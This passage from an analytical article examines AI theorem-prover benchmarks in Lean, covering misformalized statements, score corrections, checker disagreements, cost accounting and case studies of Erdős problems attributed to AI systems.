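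The team also wrote a formal proof for every problem in the corrected versions, which should rule out unprovable statements. However, Ammanamanchi and colleagues report eight certified faults in each version, including three counterexamples. A vacuous statement can still have a proof, but one with a counterexample cannot, so either the two groups examined different copies or one of them is mistaken about those three statements.

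The third audit covered a smaller, more varied set of statements: 50 research results, 34 test lemmas, 9 lemmas about new definitions and 7 textbook results. It found 14 unfaithful statements, of which four were unprovable and three were weaker than intended. *Formal Conjectures* does not divide the 14 by category. But about 98% of the collection's test lemmas and definition lemmas have proofs, so the four unprovable statements are probably among the 57 research and textbook results. If so, about 7% of those 57 are unprovable.

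| Benchmark | Statements | Method | Unprovable | Easier than intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks in 13 variants | 10,318, with repeats | Automatic checkers | 79 counterexamples, with repeats | Not measured |
| miniF2F | 488 | People compared every statement with its source | 16 (3.3%) | 169 (34.6%) |
| DeepMind solved subset | 100 | Repository fixes, manual and model-assisted checks | 4 (4%) | 3 (3%) |

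The rates of unprovable statements in the last two rows are close, although four cases are too few for a precise comparison. The rates of easier statements differ by a factor of more than ten, partly because Ospanov and colleagues counted a statement as simplified if it had a helpful extra hypothesis.

Checkers that don't compare a formal statement with the original prose problem miss many of the faults in miniF2F. They certified 13 faults in Yang's early port and 6 in his current one, while human readers found 185 statements in miniF2F that were unprovable or too easy. A simplified statement is usually true, with consistent hypotheses and no risky arithmetic, so these checkers have nothing to detect.

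### How corrections change a prover's score

An unprovable statement lowers scores because no system can solve it, yet it still counts in the denominator. To measure this effect, Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements with certified faults from four datasets and corrected them. Neither DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B nor Kimina-Prover-8B had solved any of the originals. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

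Statements that are easier than intended raise scores. The same researchers found that pass rates fell when they replaced the weakened statements in ProofNet with those in ProofNet#, a manually corrected version.

Unprovable statements lower a prover's score and simplified ones can raise it, so the two effects can partly cancel in one benchmark. Ospanov and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the v2s formal statements of the 244 problems in miniF2F's test set. It solved 5 of the 13 problems whose original statements were unprovable. But it solved 7 fewer of the 40 simplified problems and 10 fewer of the 45 excessively simplified ones than it had with the original statements. Its total score fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, or by about 13 problems.

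These three groups explain much less of the change for another prover, Goedel-V2. Its score fell from 82.0% to 74.2%, a net loss of 19 problems, but the groups account for a net loss of only 2. The other 17 came from problems outside the groups. Some of those statements may also have changed, and the model may have seen the old wording in training, but the published figures do not separate these causes.

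Unprovable statements also limit scores. With 13 of them among the 244 test problems, no prover can score above 94.7% on the original version. The scores above 99% that *Formal Conjectures* reports for the best systems must therefore come from a version with most of these statements repaired.

The DeepMind maintainers argue that the 14 unfaithful statements in their own subset have minimal impact on the published scores. The systems prove the Lean statements as written, so a fault changes what a success means but doesn't invalidate the proof. At most two of the statements have a trivial shortcut. The scores range from 22.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a single answer and no tools, to 68% for Claude Opus 5, with access to Lean.

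The argument is convincing for a gap of 46 points, which two undeserved points cannot explain. It is weaker for close results. Claude Opus 5 scored 68% and AlphaProof Nexus 66%, each in a single run, so the two possible shortcuts could explain the whole gap. The four unprovable statements lower every system's maximum score equally and do not affect the ranking. Without them, Claude Opus 5 would have solved 68 of 96, or 71%.

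### When the system must also translate the problem

In most of these tests, a prover receives a finished Lean statement, whereas an olympiad contestant receives prose. Ospanov and colleagues wanted to know how well AI systems would do if they also started from prose. Herald's developers had reported 97% accuracy on miniF2F for their translator, and Kimina's developers had reported that their prover solved 70.8% of the problems. If both figures were sound and the errors independent, the two systems together would succeed on about 69% of the problems.

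The team instead measured whole pipelines, in which one model translates the prose and another tries to prove the resulting statement. Under the lenient rule, any proof that Lean accepts earns credit. Under the strict rule, modeled on olympiad grading, a proof of an oversimplified problem earns nothing. The table gives percentages for the 244 test problems. Every pipeline uses Kimina's translator.

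| Prover | Original, formal statement supplied | Original, pipeline, lenient | Original, pipeline, strict | v2s, pipeline, strict | v2c, pipeline, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2 | 60.2 | 35.2 | 58.6 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4 | 69.7 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 52.5 |
| Goedel-V2 | 82.0 | 77.5 | 49.2 | 69.7 | 61.5 |

On the original benchmark, about 25 to 30 percentage points of each pipeline's lenient score came from proofs that did not match the intended problem. With the same models, strict scores are much higher on the corrected versions. The corrected prose is clearer and corresponds to a provable statement, so a faithful translation is more likely to earn credit. The abstract reports a rise from 40% to 70%, but those figures appear to come from different provers. With Goedel-V2 alone, the score rose from 49.2% to 69.7%.

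Under the lenient rule, the same corrections lowered Goedel-V2's score from 77.5% to 74.2% on v2s and to 65.6% on v2c. So the scoring rule, as well as the fault, can affect whether a correction raises or lowers a score.

Much of the gap between the reported and measured results came from using a language model to judge translations. When Herald had up to 128 attempts per problem, the automatic judge accepted its translations for 97.5% of the test problems, but human experts accepted only 62.7%. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that more attempts give the judge more chances to approve a bad translation. With one attempt per problem, the judge was too strict, accepting 58.6% of Kimina's translations while people accepted 88.1%. Because the judge can err in either direction, readers cannot correct published figures by subtracting a fixed amount.

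### Competing versions and changes in Lean

Correcting a benchmark creates another version of it. The versions of miniF2F now include the original release, one from a 2023 paper on proof sketches, Yang's Lean 4 port, versions from the Kimina team and the company Harmonic, and the two revisions v2s and v2c. They differ in their corrections and sometimes in their splits into training and test problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that papers often do not specify which version they used.

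Comparing scores from different versions of a benchmark can reverse a ranking. Goedel-V2 scored 82.0% on the original test statements and 74.2% on v2s. A new prover that scored 78% on v2s would have done better than Goedel-V2 on the same problems, but a reader who had only the older figure would conclude that it was worse. The version names are also easy to confuse. The "s" and "c" in v2s and v2c stand for "simplified" and "competition", but Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the two versions as the "statement" and "complete" splits.

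A benchmark can also change because Lean and Mathlib change. One ProofNet exercise, from Rudin's analysis textbook, asks for a proof that any closed subset of a separable metric space consists of a perfect set and at most countably many other points. A perfect set is a closed set in which every point is a limit of other points of the set. Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set when ProofNet appeared, so ProofNet wrote the condition out in terms of cluster points. ProofNet# uses the definition that Mathlib later added. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, but a prover given the older one must first prove that equivalence before it can use Mathlib's many theorems about its own definition.

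A problem can become easier without any edit to its statement, for example when Mathlib adds a theorem that the proof needs. The DeepMind maintainers try to control this with release tags. In the tag `bench-v1-lean4.27.0`, `bench-v1` identifies the version of the problem set and `lean4.27.0` the version of Lean. The maintainers never change a released snapshot, and they put corrections only into the next version of the problem set. *Formal Conjectures* therefore recommends reporting the subset name and the tag with every score.

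This stability means that the known faults remain in the first version. Anyone who wants to compare a new system with the published scores has to run it on all 14 unfaithful statements, including the four that nobody can prove. A corrected version gives a more meaningful score, but the older systems then need to be run again, which can be expensive, or impossible if their developers have withdrawn them.

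### Why the rates do not carry over to open problems

The audits sampled problems with known solutions, so they don't justify applying a 14% error rate to the DeepMind collection's 1,642 open statements, which would make about 230 of them unfaithful. Ospanov and colleagues could test every corrected statement by writing a proof of it, which nobody can do for an open problem. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the risk of misformalization remains until someone provides a full proof.

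The true rate for open problems could be higher or lower. Research conjectures depend more on new definitions and unstated conventions than competition problems do, so there are more ways to formalize them incorrectly. But the DeepMind maintainers regularly run provers on their problems, which has probably exposed many of the faults that made a problem easy. Faults can also go unnoticed when solutions are known. miniF2F, for example, had been public for about four years before Ospanov and colleagues published their audit.

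A fault's effect on the score is also harder to measure for open problems. For miniF2F, researchers could run the same prover on the faulty and corrected versions and compare the scores. If no current prover can solve either a faulty open statement or its correction, both versions score zero and the comparison doesn't reveal the fault.

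## Running provers on open problems and scoring them

Open problems have no answer key, so a prover succeeds when a checker accepts its proof. Its score also depends on which problems it attempted, how much it could spend on each, and whether anyone reported the failures. In the main runs so far, the best system's success rate has ranged from 2.5% to 44%, and differences between the problem sets explain much of that range.

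### Fixing the terms in advance

Organisers of a run should publish the list of problems first and then report the outcome for every problem. Otherwise the success rate has no clear denominator. Jiang and colleagues discuss a project in which an AI system worked in prose on 700 conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open, and human experts evaluated what it found. The project reported 13 successes, but 13 out of 700 is not a rate of successful proof, because some of the 13 were solutions the system found in the literature and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 conjectures were open.

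The organisers also need their own copy of each formal statement, fixed before the run, so that nobody can adjust the statement to suit a proof. Fixing statements in advance is useful outside benchmarks too. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. *Formal Conjectures* reports that a formal proof then confirmed the result against a statement already in the collection.

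Every system should have the same budget. Researchers often count attempts, but an attempt has no standard size. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta on a simple prover of that name, gives two examples. A single reported attempt by the prover Goedel-Architect can include up to 16 revisions of its proof plan, and one by AxProverBase can include 50 rounds of work. Counting tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, has a similar problem, because an output token can cost up to 100 times as much as an input token that the provider has stored from an earlier call. Moalla and colleagues therefore compare systems by cost in dollars. This measures what a user would pay, which is not quite the same as the amount of computation, because companies set their own prices.

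Finally, each model should run in the same software and without human help. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the people behind announced AI discoveries are probably skilled mathematicians who have not published their prompts, so readers cannot tell how much human insight guided the search.

### What the checker guarantees

In OEIS Open, Adamczewski ran each attempt in three containers (isolated software environments), none with network access. The model worked in the first, the second compiled the finished proof with a clean copy of Lean, and the third checked it against the trusted statement. Only the text of the proof left the model's container, so nothing else the model did there could affect the verdict. FrontierMath Erdős uses two containers because its checker also compiles the proof.

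OEIS Open used SafeVerify to check that submitted statements matched the originals, and FrontierMath Erdős used Comparator. Both programs accept a submission only if the theorem and every definition it depends on are identical to the trusted versions, the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and the kernel has rechecked the whole proof. These guarantees depend on the kernel, the checker and the isolation of the containers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that Lean surely contains bugs, but predicts that false acceptances will be extremely rare and fairly easy to recognise.

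The checker compares one piece of Lean code with another and does not take the prose version of the problem as input. If the trusted copy were the Erdős–Straus version that rounds down, both programs would accept its trivial proof. A "verified" entry in a table of results is therefore no evidence that the problem was translated faithfully into Lean.

### The main runs

Tsoukalas and colleagues reported the first large run in a May 2026 preprint, which *Science* later published. Their prover, AlphaProof Nexus, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro in a series of episodes. In each one, the model edits a Lean file, reads the compiler's error messages and tries again. If gaps remain at the end, it writes notes for the next episode. In the full version, several copies of the model share a pool of partial proofs, which a cheaper model ranks by how promising they look. The copies can also call AlphaProof to fill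 individual gaps.

The team allowed up to 3,000 episodes for each of the 353 Erdős statements, and the prover resolved 9, some of them parts or variants of larger problems. It also proved 44 of the 492 conjectures about integer sequences. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* compares the Erdős result with Tao's earlier estimate that AI systems succeed on one to two percent of Erdős problems, mostly the easier ones. The prover's 2.5% is slightly higher, but it is a share of formal statements, and some problems have several.

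For two of the Erdős problems, the prover's first proof led the team to correct the kind of density used in the statement, and the prover then solved the corrected version too. Revising a statement this way is sensible in mathematics, but a scored run should count a statement changed after a proof is found as a new problem.

In August 2026 Adamczewski published results for the same 492 conjectures with a much simpler agent. The model has a command line, a text editor, Lean, Mathlib, algebra software and a display of its remaining budget. With $50 per conjecture, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures, or 30%, while GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. On the random sample of 100 conjectures, with $200 for each, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 and GPT-5.6 Sol 43. A score on 100 conjectures has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a difference of one conjecture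 doesn't show which model is better.

FrontierMath Erdős followed in September. Five models each had one attempt at each of Bloom's 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Four models resolved none, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. It disproved Problem 74, on infinite graphs that are nearly bipartite, and proved Problem 126, which concerns the primes that divide at least one sum of two different numbers from a set of n positive integers. Erdős conjectured that the smallest possible number of such primes grows faster than log n.

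At the end of October, Moalla and colleagues reported running their prover, h1, on 236 statements marked as open in the DeepMind collection. h1 keeps one model working on a proof until a checker accepts it or the budget runs out, and summarises the work so far after each rejected submission. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it settled eight of the statements, including three conjectures about integer sequences, two in graph theory, and the existence of a particular highly entangled quantum state.

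| Run | Best system | Limit per statement | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, Erdős | AlphaProof Nexus | 3,000 episodes | 9 of 353 (2.5%) |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, OEIS | AlphaProof Nexus | – | 44 of 492 (8.9%) |
| OEIS Open, full set | Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 147 of 492 (29.9%) |
| OEIS Open, sample | Claude Fable 5 | $200 | 44 of 100 (44%) |
| FrontierMath Erdős | GPT-6 Astra | $300 | 2 of 68 (2.9%) |
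| Moalla and colleagues | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 8 of 236 (3.4%) |

### Simple and elaborate agents

The rise from 44 to 147 on the same 492 statements, at a similar average cost per success, does not by itself show that the simple agent is better, because the models and the scoring rules also differed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two to three months after the model inside AlphaProof Nexus. Tsoukalas and colleagues counted a conjecture only after a person had found it correctly formalized and previously unproven, whereas Adamczewski counted every proof that the checker accepted. A misformalized statement could therefore add to the 147 but not to the 44. Adamczewski argues that faulty statements are unlikely to favour one model much over another. That is reasonable for models scored under the same rule, but it does not apply to a comparison with the 44, which people had reviewed.

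Comparisons that keep the model fixed are better evidence. Tsoukalas and colleagues tried a basic version of their prover, with no shared pool and no access to AlphaProof, on the nine Erdős statements, and it solved them all. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of them but cost about twice as much on the rest. The comparison favoured the full version, because the nine were the statements it had already solved. Moalla and colleagues later found that on five Erdős problems, a single long attempt by h1, using the same model, matched or beat the full version on both success rate and cost.

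Adamczewski also tried giving models 476,000 mathematics papers and, separately, using a more complex agent that could delegate work and keep a memory. Neither change improved the score on his sample.

Even a simple agent has to be designed well, though. On 100 competition problems, Moalla and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash scored below Claude Opus 4.5 in one simple loop but above it in h1 with the same budget, because Gemini used h1's tools more efficiently. A published score therefore measures both a model and the software around it, and changing the software can reverse a ranking.

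### When two checkers disagree

The figure of 147 came from SafeVerify. As a cross-check, Adamczewski ran Comparator on all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions. For five conjectures, all with defective Lean statements, Comparator rejected solutions that SafeVerify had accepted. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because SafeVerify ran out of computing resources. The total became 147 − 5 + 2 = 144, which lowered the score from 30% to 29%.

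Seven verdicts changed, for a net change of three. Five of them concern faults in the benchmark, and the other two were correct proofs that had received no credit. Comparator checks only Lean code, so its verdicts on the five faulty statements must have resulted from something in their code rather than from any difference between the code and the OEIS text. A mistranslated conjecture that is otherwise normal Lean would pass both programs, so their agreement on the other 142 solutions is no evidence that those statements are faithful.

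Adamczewski rechecked only one model's submissions, so the scores for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash could also shift by a few conjectures. He plans to use Comparator in future versions of the benchmark. A change of one percentage point between versions might then come from the checker rather than the model.

### What a solution costs

Published costs often cover only the successful attempts. Tsoukalas and colleagues report a few hundred dollars per solved Erdős problem, but say this does not include the cost of searching all 353. For illustration, if every statement had cost $300 whether or not the prover solved it, the whole search would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine successes.

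Counting failed attempts also raises the cost per solution for OEIS Open. Claude Opus 4.8 spent an average of $10 on each conjecture it resolved. If its 345 failures all ran to the $50 limit, the run cost about $18,700 in total, or $127 per resolved conjecture. For FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom estimate roughly $10,000 per solution, including failures, which they consider modest for an important open problem.

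Spending more on each conjecture helps, but with diminishing returns. In OEIS Open, a tenfold increase in spending raised the success rate by around ten percentage points. Adamczewski saw no clear plateau by $200, and he expects the best models would resolve about 216 of the 492 conjectures at that budget.

Even a budget in dollars can be inaccurate if the model's prices are not yet known. OpenAI had not published prices for GPT-6 Astra when Adamczewski and Bloom ran it, so their software calculated costs using the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that stopped at a nominal $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and removed a disproof of Problem 1 because it had cost $405. Without the correction, the score would have been 3 of 68.

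The correction makes the comparison with the other four models fairer, but it cannot recreate the intended conditions. When GPT-6 Astra had actually spent $300, its display still showed about $140 left. The model might have worked differently if the display had shown that its money was running out.

### Repeated attempts

Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent. They keep these results separate from the benchmark score. Counting all attempts, the model resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once:

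| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, from 1931, concerns sets of n positive integers in which all subsets have different sums, such as the powers of 2 from 1 to 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by proving that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest member below that fraction of 2^n. Problems 548 and 571 concern how many edges a graph can have without containing a given smaller graph.

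All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The extra $200,000 bought three more solutions, at about $67,000 each. Adamczewski and Bloom tried 56 of the 63 remaining conjectures between two and five times each, and none of those 172 attempts succeeded.

The gap between 3% and 0% is only two problems, but the repeated attempts help in interpreting it. GPT-6 Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, and each solution cost less than $300. The other four models tried each problem once and failed all eight times. The agent varied between some of the ten attempts, but the results are still strong evidence of a real difference between GPT-6 Astra and the others on these two problems. GPT-6 Astra solved Problems 1, 548 and 571 only some of the time, so a single run with a larger budget might have solved anywhere from two to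 five problems.

Adamczewski and Bloom quickly examined the six disproofs of Problem 74 and the four proofs of Problem 126, and found three distinct arguments for each problem. They caution that such judgements are subjective. If their counts are right, the model was probably not reproducing a single memorized proof.

### Frozen subsets that run out of open problems

A list of open problems changes as people solve them, which makes scores from different months hard to compare. The DeepMind maintainers therefore keep all 100 statements in their random sample, `FC100OpenSet1`, even after somebody solves them. This lets a new system attempt the same list as an old one, provided both use the same version of the statements.

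Every system started at 0% on this subset by definition, because the maintainers would have marked any statement with a known proof as solved. Their own first runs, with modest budgets for Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus, also solved none. The 17 statements that they have since reclassified as solved fall into three groups:

- 13 now have a formal proof, either in the collection or in an outside project that it links to.
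- 1 follows from a related conjecture that somebody resolved.
- 3 turned out to have been settled in the literature already.

One of the statements since settled is a conjecture by Ralf Stephan about an integer sequence, which a group of mathematicians resolved with AI assistance. The 17% combines the work of people and several AI systems over many months, with no common budget, so it is not a score for any one system. Three of the problems were also never open.

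The open problems in FrontierMath Erdős have been solved faster. The online list for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark shows that 17 of its 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October 2026, two months after the benchmark began. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs in October. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so again this is not a benchmark score.

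Once these solutions enter training data, fair comparisons will have to leave out the conjectures they settle. This was not yet necessary in October, because the latest published training cutoff among the tested models was June 2026, before any of the solutions. Scores will drop when these conjectures are excluded. GPT-6 Astra's two benchmark successes are both among the 17 settled conjectures, so it would score zero on the remaining 51. If a future model could solve 12 of the original 68, including ten of the 17, it would score 18% on the full list and 4% on the 51. Excluding the 17 keeps leaked solutions from affecting the score, but it also removes the problems that current methods were most able to solve.

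The DeepMind maintainers respond to depletion by releasing new subsets, which again start at 0%. The old subsets keep their faulty statements, which a system may still prove, so *Formal Conjectures* calls for manual inspection of any result on an open conjecture.

### What a score leaves out

A model receives no credit for a correct argument that it cannot write in Lean within the budget. For the unit distance problem, the proof from OpenAI's model was 18 pages long, and the Lean version that followed had 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI. Most of the extra work came from one deep theorem that the paper could cite but Mathlib did not contain. A model that found the same 18-page proof during a $300 attempt would almost certainly have scored zero. Success is therefore more likely on problems with elementary solutions, and Adamczewski and Bloom describe the disproof of Problem 74 as elementary.

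Scores also leave out partial progress, including reductions to famous open problems. Mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus told Tsoukalas and colleagues that failed attempts improved their understanding of a problem, because a formal sketch shows exactly which steps are missing. But a sketch with only one gap may be no closer to a proof. When the team examined the highest-rated sketches from failed attempts, they often found the whole difficulty of the problem in one unproved lemma that restated the conjecture in slightly different words. In other sketches, the prover cited an unproved lemma as an established result, and the team found that no such result existed. Partial credit for completed steps would reward such sketches.

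An automatic score can also include successes that people would reject. Several of the 236 statements that Moalla and colleagues tried had short disproofs because they were misformalized. One, a statement of the Poincaré conjecture, was missing a hypothesis. The team reported these disproofs separately from its eight solutions, but a benchmark that counts every accepted disproof would have counted them as successes. Bloom's review makes such faults less likely in the 18 statements that Epoch AI's pipeline wrote for FrontierMath Erdős, but Epoch AI wrote at the launch that its staff were not Lean experts and that it was seeking further review.

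Epoch AI suggests that failures will still be informative after solutions have leaked into training data. If a later model fails on a problem that an earlier one solved, the later model is presumably weaker at mathematics. But GPT-6 Astra failed on Problem 548 in two of three attempts, so one failure there by a later model would be weak evidence. A failure on Problem 74, which GPT-6 Astra solved in all six attempts, would be much stronger evidence.

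## Deciding whether the intended problem was solved

Adamczewski points out that a misformalized conjecture is likely to be easier to resolve than a correct one, so faulty statements make up a larger share of those a prover solves than of those it attempts. People therefore have to review accepted proofs even if experts have already read the statements.

### How a few bad statements can fill a list of successes

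Suppose a collection has 1,000 formal statements, of which 50 are wrong (these numbers are invented). If 25 of the wrong statements are so easy that any good prover settles them, a prover that also solves 3% of the 950 faithful statements gains another 28.5 solves on average. About 47% of its successes are then spurious, although only 5% of the statements were wrong. A prover that solves 30% of the faithful statements has the same 25 spurious solves but an average of 285 genuine ones, so only about 8% of its successes are spurious.

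| Wrong statements in 1,000 | Solve rate on faithful statements | Spurious solves | Genuine solves | Spurious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3% | 25 | 28.5 | 47% |
| 50 | 30% | 25 | 285 | 8% |
| 10 | 3% | 5 | 29.7 | 14% |

In general, if w is the share of statements that are wrong, e the share of wrong statements that are easy, and s the solve rate on faithful statements, the spurious share of solves is we / (we + (1 − w)s). This assumes the prover solves none of the other wrong statements. If it solved them at rate s, the first share would still be about 47% and the second would rise from 8% to 10%.

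The two solve rates are close to those provers have achieved on Erdős problems and on integer sequences. Even among the 492 sequence conjectures, about 12 would be both wrong and easy if the invented proportions held, and most of those would probably be among the 147 that Claude Opus 4.8 solved.

### Erdős Problem 124: two questions under one number

Aristotle proved the Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 in November 2025. The Lean statement contained an unintended hypothesis that turned out to be harmless. The discrepancy between two versions of the problem in the literature was more serious.

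The problem concerns whole numbers 3 ≤ d₁ < d₂ < … < dᵣ for which the fractions 1/(dᵢ − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of these numbers, using each power of each dᵢ at most once.

The problem is easy if the powers include dᵢ⁰ = 1. List all the powers in increasing order, with a separate 1 for each dᵢ, and let M be any number in the list after the 1s. For each d, the powers of d below M add up to (q − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (M − 1)/(d − 1), where q is the first power of d that is at least M. Adding over all the d's gives at least M − 1, so M is at most one more than the sum of the numbers before it. A list that starts with 1 and has this property can produce every positive integer, because if the earlier numbers produce everything up to S, including M extends the range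 to S + M without a gap.

For 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. Sums of the first three numbers give every whole number up to 3, including the 3 extends this to 6, including the 4 extends it to 10, and so on.

In 1996 Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had made a harder conjecture, that if the dᵢ have no common factor, the same conclusion holds even after discarding the 1s and any fixed number of further small powers. The argument above then fails, because the smallest number in the list is at least 3. Without the 1s, the condition on common factors is necessary, because if every dᵢ is a multiple of 3, so is every sum. Erdős later repeated the problem without that condition and in wording that can be read as allowing the 1s. The Lean version followed this easier reading.

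Early announcements presented Aristotle's proof as the solution of a problem that had been open for nearly thirty years. Participants on Bloom's website then pointed out that the proved statement differed from the 1996 conjecture, and the entry now lists the two questions separately. The Lean proof is valid and answers a question that Erdős published, but it does not resolve the 1996 conjecture. Finding the mismatch required reading the 1996 paper, because the formal statement matched one of the published versions and a proof checker could not have detected the problem.

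### Erdős Problem 728: a partial result and its repair

Erdős Problem 728 asks how far a + b can exceed n when a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. The literal Lean version had a few-line proof that used n = 1. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, notes that the excess can also be huge if a and b are allowed to be very large. One way to exclude such cases is to require both a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n for some positive ε.

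On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof by Aristotle, which had worked from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one version of the problem, but the website's wording was too vague to show whether Erdős had meant that version. Commenters there agreed to call the proof a partial result and identified the version they thought he had intended. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. Its answer was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof from the new argument.

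In Sothanaphan's write-up, the theorem says that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < 1/2, there are infinitely many triples a, b, n such that

- a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!,
- a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, and
- a + b − n lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

This also implies the corrected statement in the DeepMind collection, which has a similar upper bound on the excess but no separate upper limit on a and b.

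The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The first condition then becomes the requirement that the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) divide C(2m, m). For example, m = 5 and k = 2 give a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10, and C(7, 2) = 21 divides C(10, 5) = 252.

By Kummer's theorem, the exponent of a prime p in C(2m, m) is the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. The proof therefore uses an m that produces many carries for every prime up to 2k, while none of m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. Primes above 2k need no extra condition, because if a power of such a prime divides one of these numbers, the last digits of m are large enough to force the carries. Once M is large, a suitable m exists between M and 2M, because the values that fail these conditions are too few to fill the range. Unlike the trick with n = 1, this argument deals with the difficulty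 the problem was meant to pose.

Calling the problem "solved autonomously by AI" also implied that no person had supplied the mathematical ideas and that the problem had not been solved before, neither of which Lean could check. Some participants thought that a person's mathematical observation had guided the second proof, until Barreto explained that nobody had provided one. Terence Tao also vouched that the proof was autonomous. One participant, who had a good record of finding earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none for this problem. The result was still close to existing work. Carl Pomerance, who had published related theorems in 2015, replied on 11 January that modifying his earlier argument should give a similar result, and he wrote it up.

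The consensus about what Erdős meant is also a judgement by people other than Erdős. It is well informed, and whether the intended problem was solved depends little on it, because the final theorem covers several reasonable versions of the problem.

### What AlphaProof Nexus settled

The nine Erdős statements that AlphaProof Nexus resolved belong to seven problems. After each solve, experts on Tsoukalas and colleagues' own team checked that the Lean statement was faithful. Adamczewski and Bloom later sorted the results by how much of each problem they settled:

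| Problem | Statements solved | What the proofs establish | Status of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 1 | A disproof of Tenenbaum's weaker variant, which also disproves the original | Resolved |
| 125 | 1 | A certain set of sums has lower density zero | Resolved |
| 152 | 1 | For a large Sidon set A, the set A + A has many isolated points | Resolved |
| 846 | 1 | An infinite set of points with the required properties exists | Resolved |
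| 741 | 2 | Part (i) under two of three readings of "density", and part (ii) | Marked solved, but one reading is open |
| 12 | 2 | Two of the three parts | Open |
| 138 | 1 | A variant that Erdős also posed | Open |

Four problems are therefore resolved without qualification, and a fifth is resolved under a particular reading. Reporting "nine Erdős problems" would count Problems 12 and 741 twice and include Problems 12 and 138, which are still open.

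Problem 741(i) asks whether a set whose pairwise sums have positive density can be split into two parts whose own pairwise sums both have positive density. The prover's answer is no for exact density, the more demanding reading, and yes for upper density. Reporting only that AI "solved" this part leaves out the answer, which depends on the reading.

For Problem 125, the first proof also used exact density. The team then changed the question to lower density, and the prover solved it again. The problem concerns sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. A lower density of zero also answers the exact-density question, because an exact density would have to equal the lower density and so couldn't be positive, but it doesn't determine the upper density.

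Problem 12 concerns sets in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. The first part asks for such a set with at least a constant times √N members up to N, and the second asks for one with more than N^(1−ε) members up to N, for any ε > 0 and large enough N. A solution to the second part also solves the first, so the two solutions are not independent. The third part, on whether the reciprocals of the members can have an infinite sum, is still open. After the team shared its solutions, others noticed that a minor change to a construction in the original paper would also have answered the first two parts.

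The result on Problem 138 is further from the main question. It shows that the gaps W(k + 1) − W(k) between consecutive van der Waerden numbers grow without bound, whereas the problem asks whether W(k)^(1/k) does. Unbounded gaps do not imply this, since the gaps between consecutive squares also grow without bound, but the kth root of k² approaches 1.

A summary of a correct formal result can still be wrong. For part (ii) of Problem 741, Tsoukalas and colleagues' table describes a set A such that however A is split in two, the sums from each part have bounded gaps. No such set exists, because one part could be a single number, which has only one sum. The summary seems to be missing a "not". Readers should check the Lean statement to see what the prover established.

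Tsoukalas and colleagues say that their system found "several misformalizations in the literature", which is too vague to calculate a rate. Besides the two density cases, they describe Problem 57 on Ben Green's list, which asks whether two spaces of functions on a commutative group are the same. The prover solved the problem for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical work suggested a counterexample to the intended version on the group of three elements, and the prover confirmed it.

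Manual review of the 44 proved sequence conjectures found no misformalizations, although the team may have discarded faulty cases before arriving at 44. Outsiders can recheck only the 38 whose proofs are in the public repository.

### Three accepted results about integer sequences

Adamczewski's tables of resolved sequence conjectures include summaries written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Three of these summaries show how much a reviewer can learn by comparing a proof with its source.

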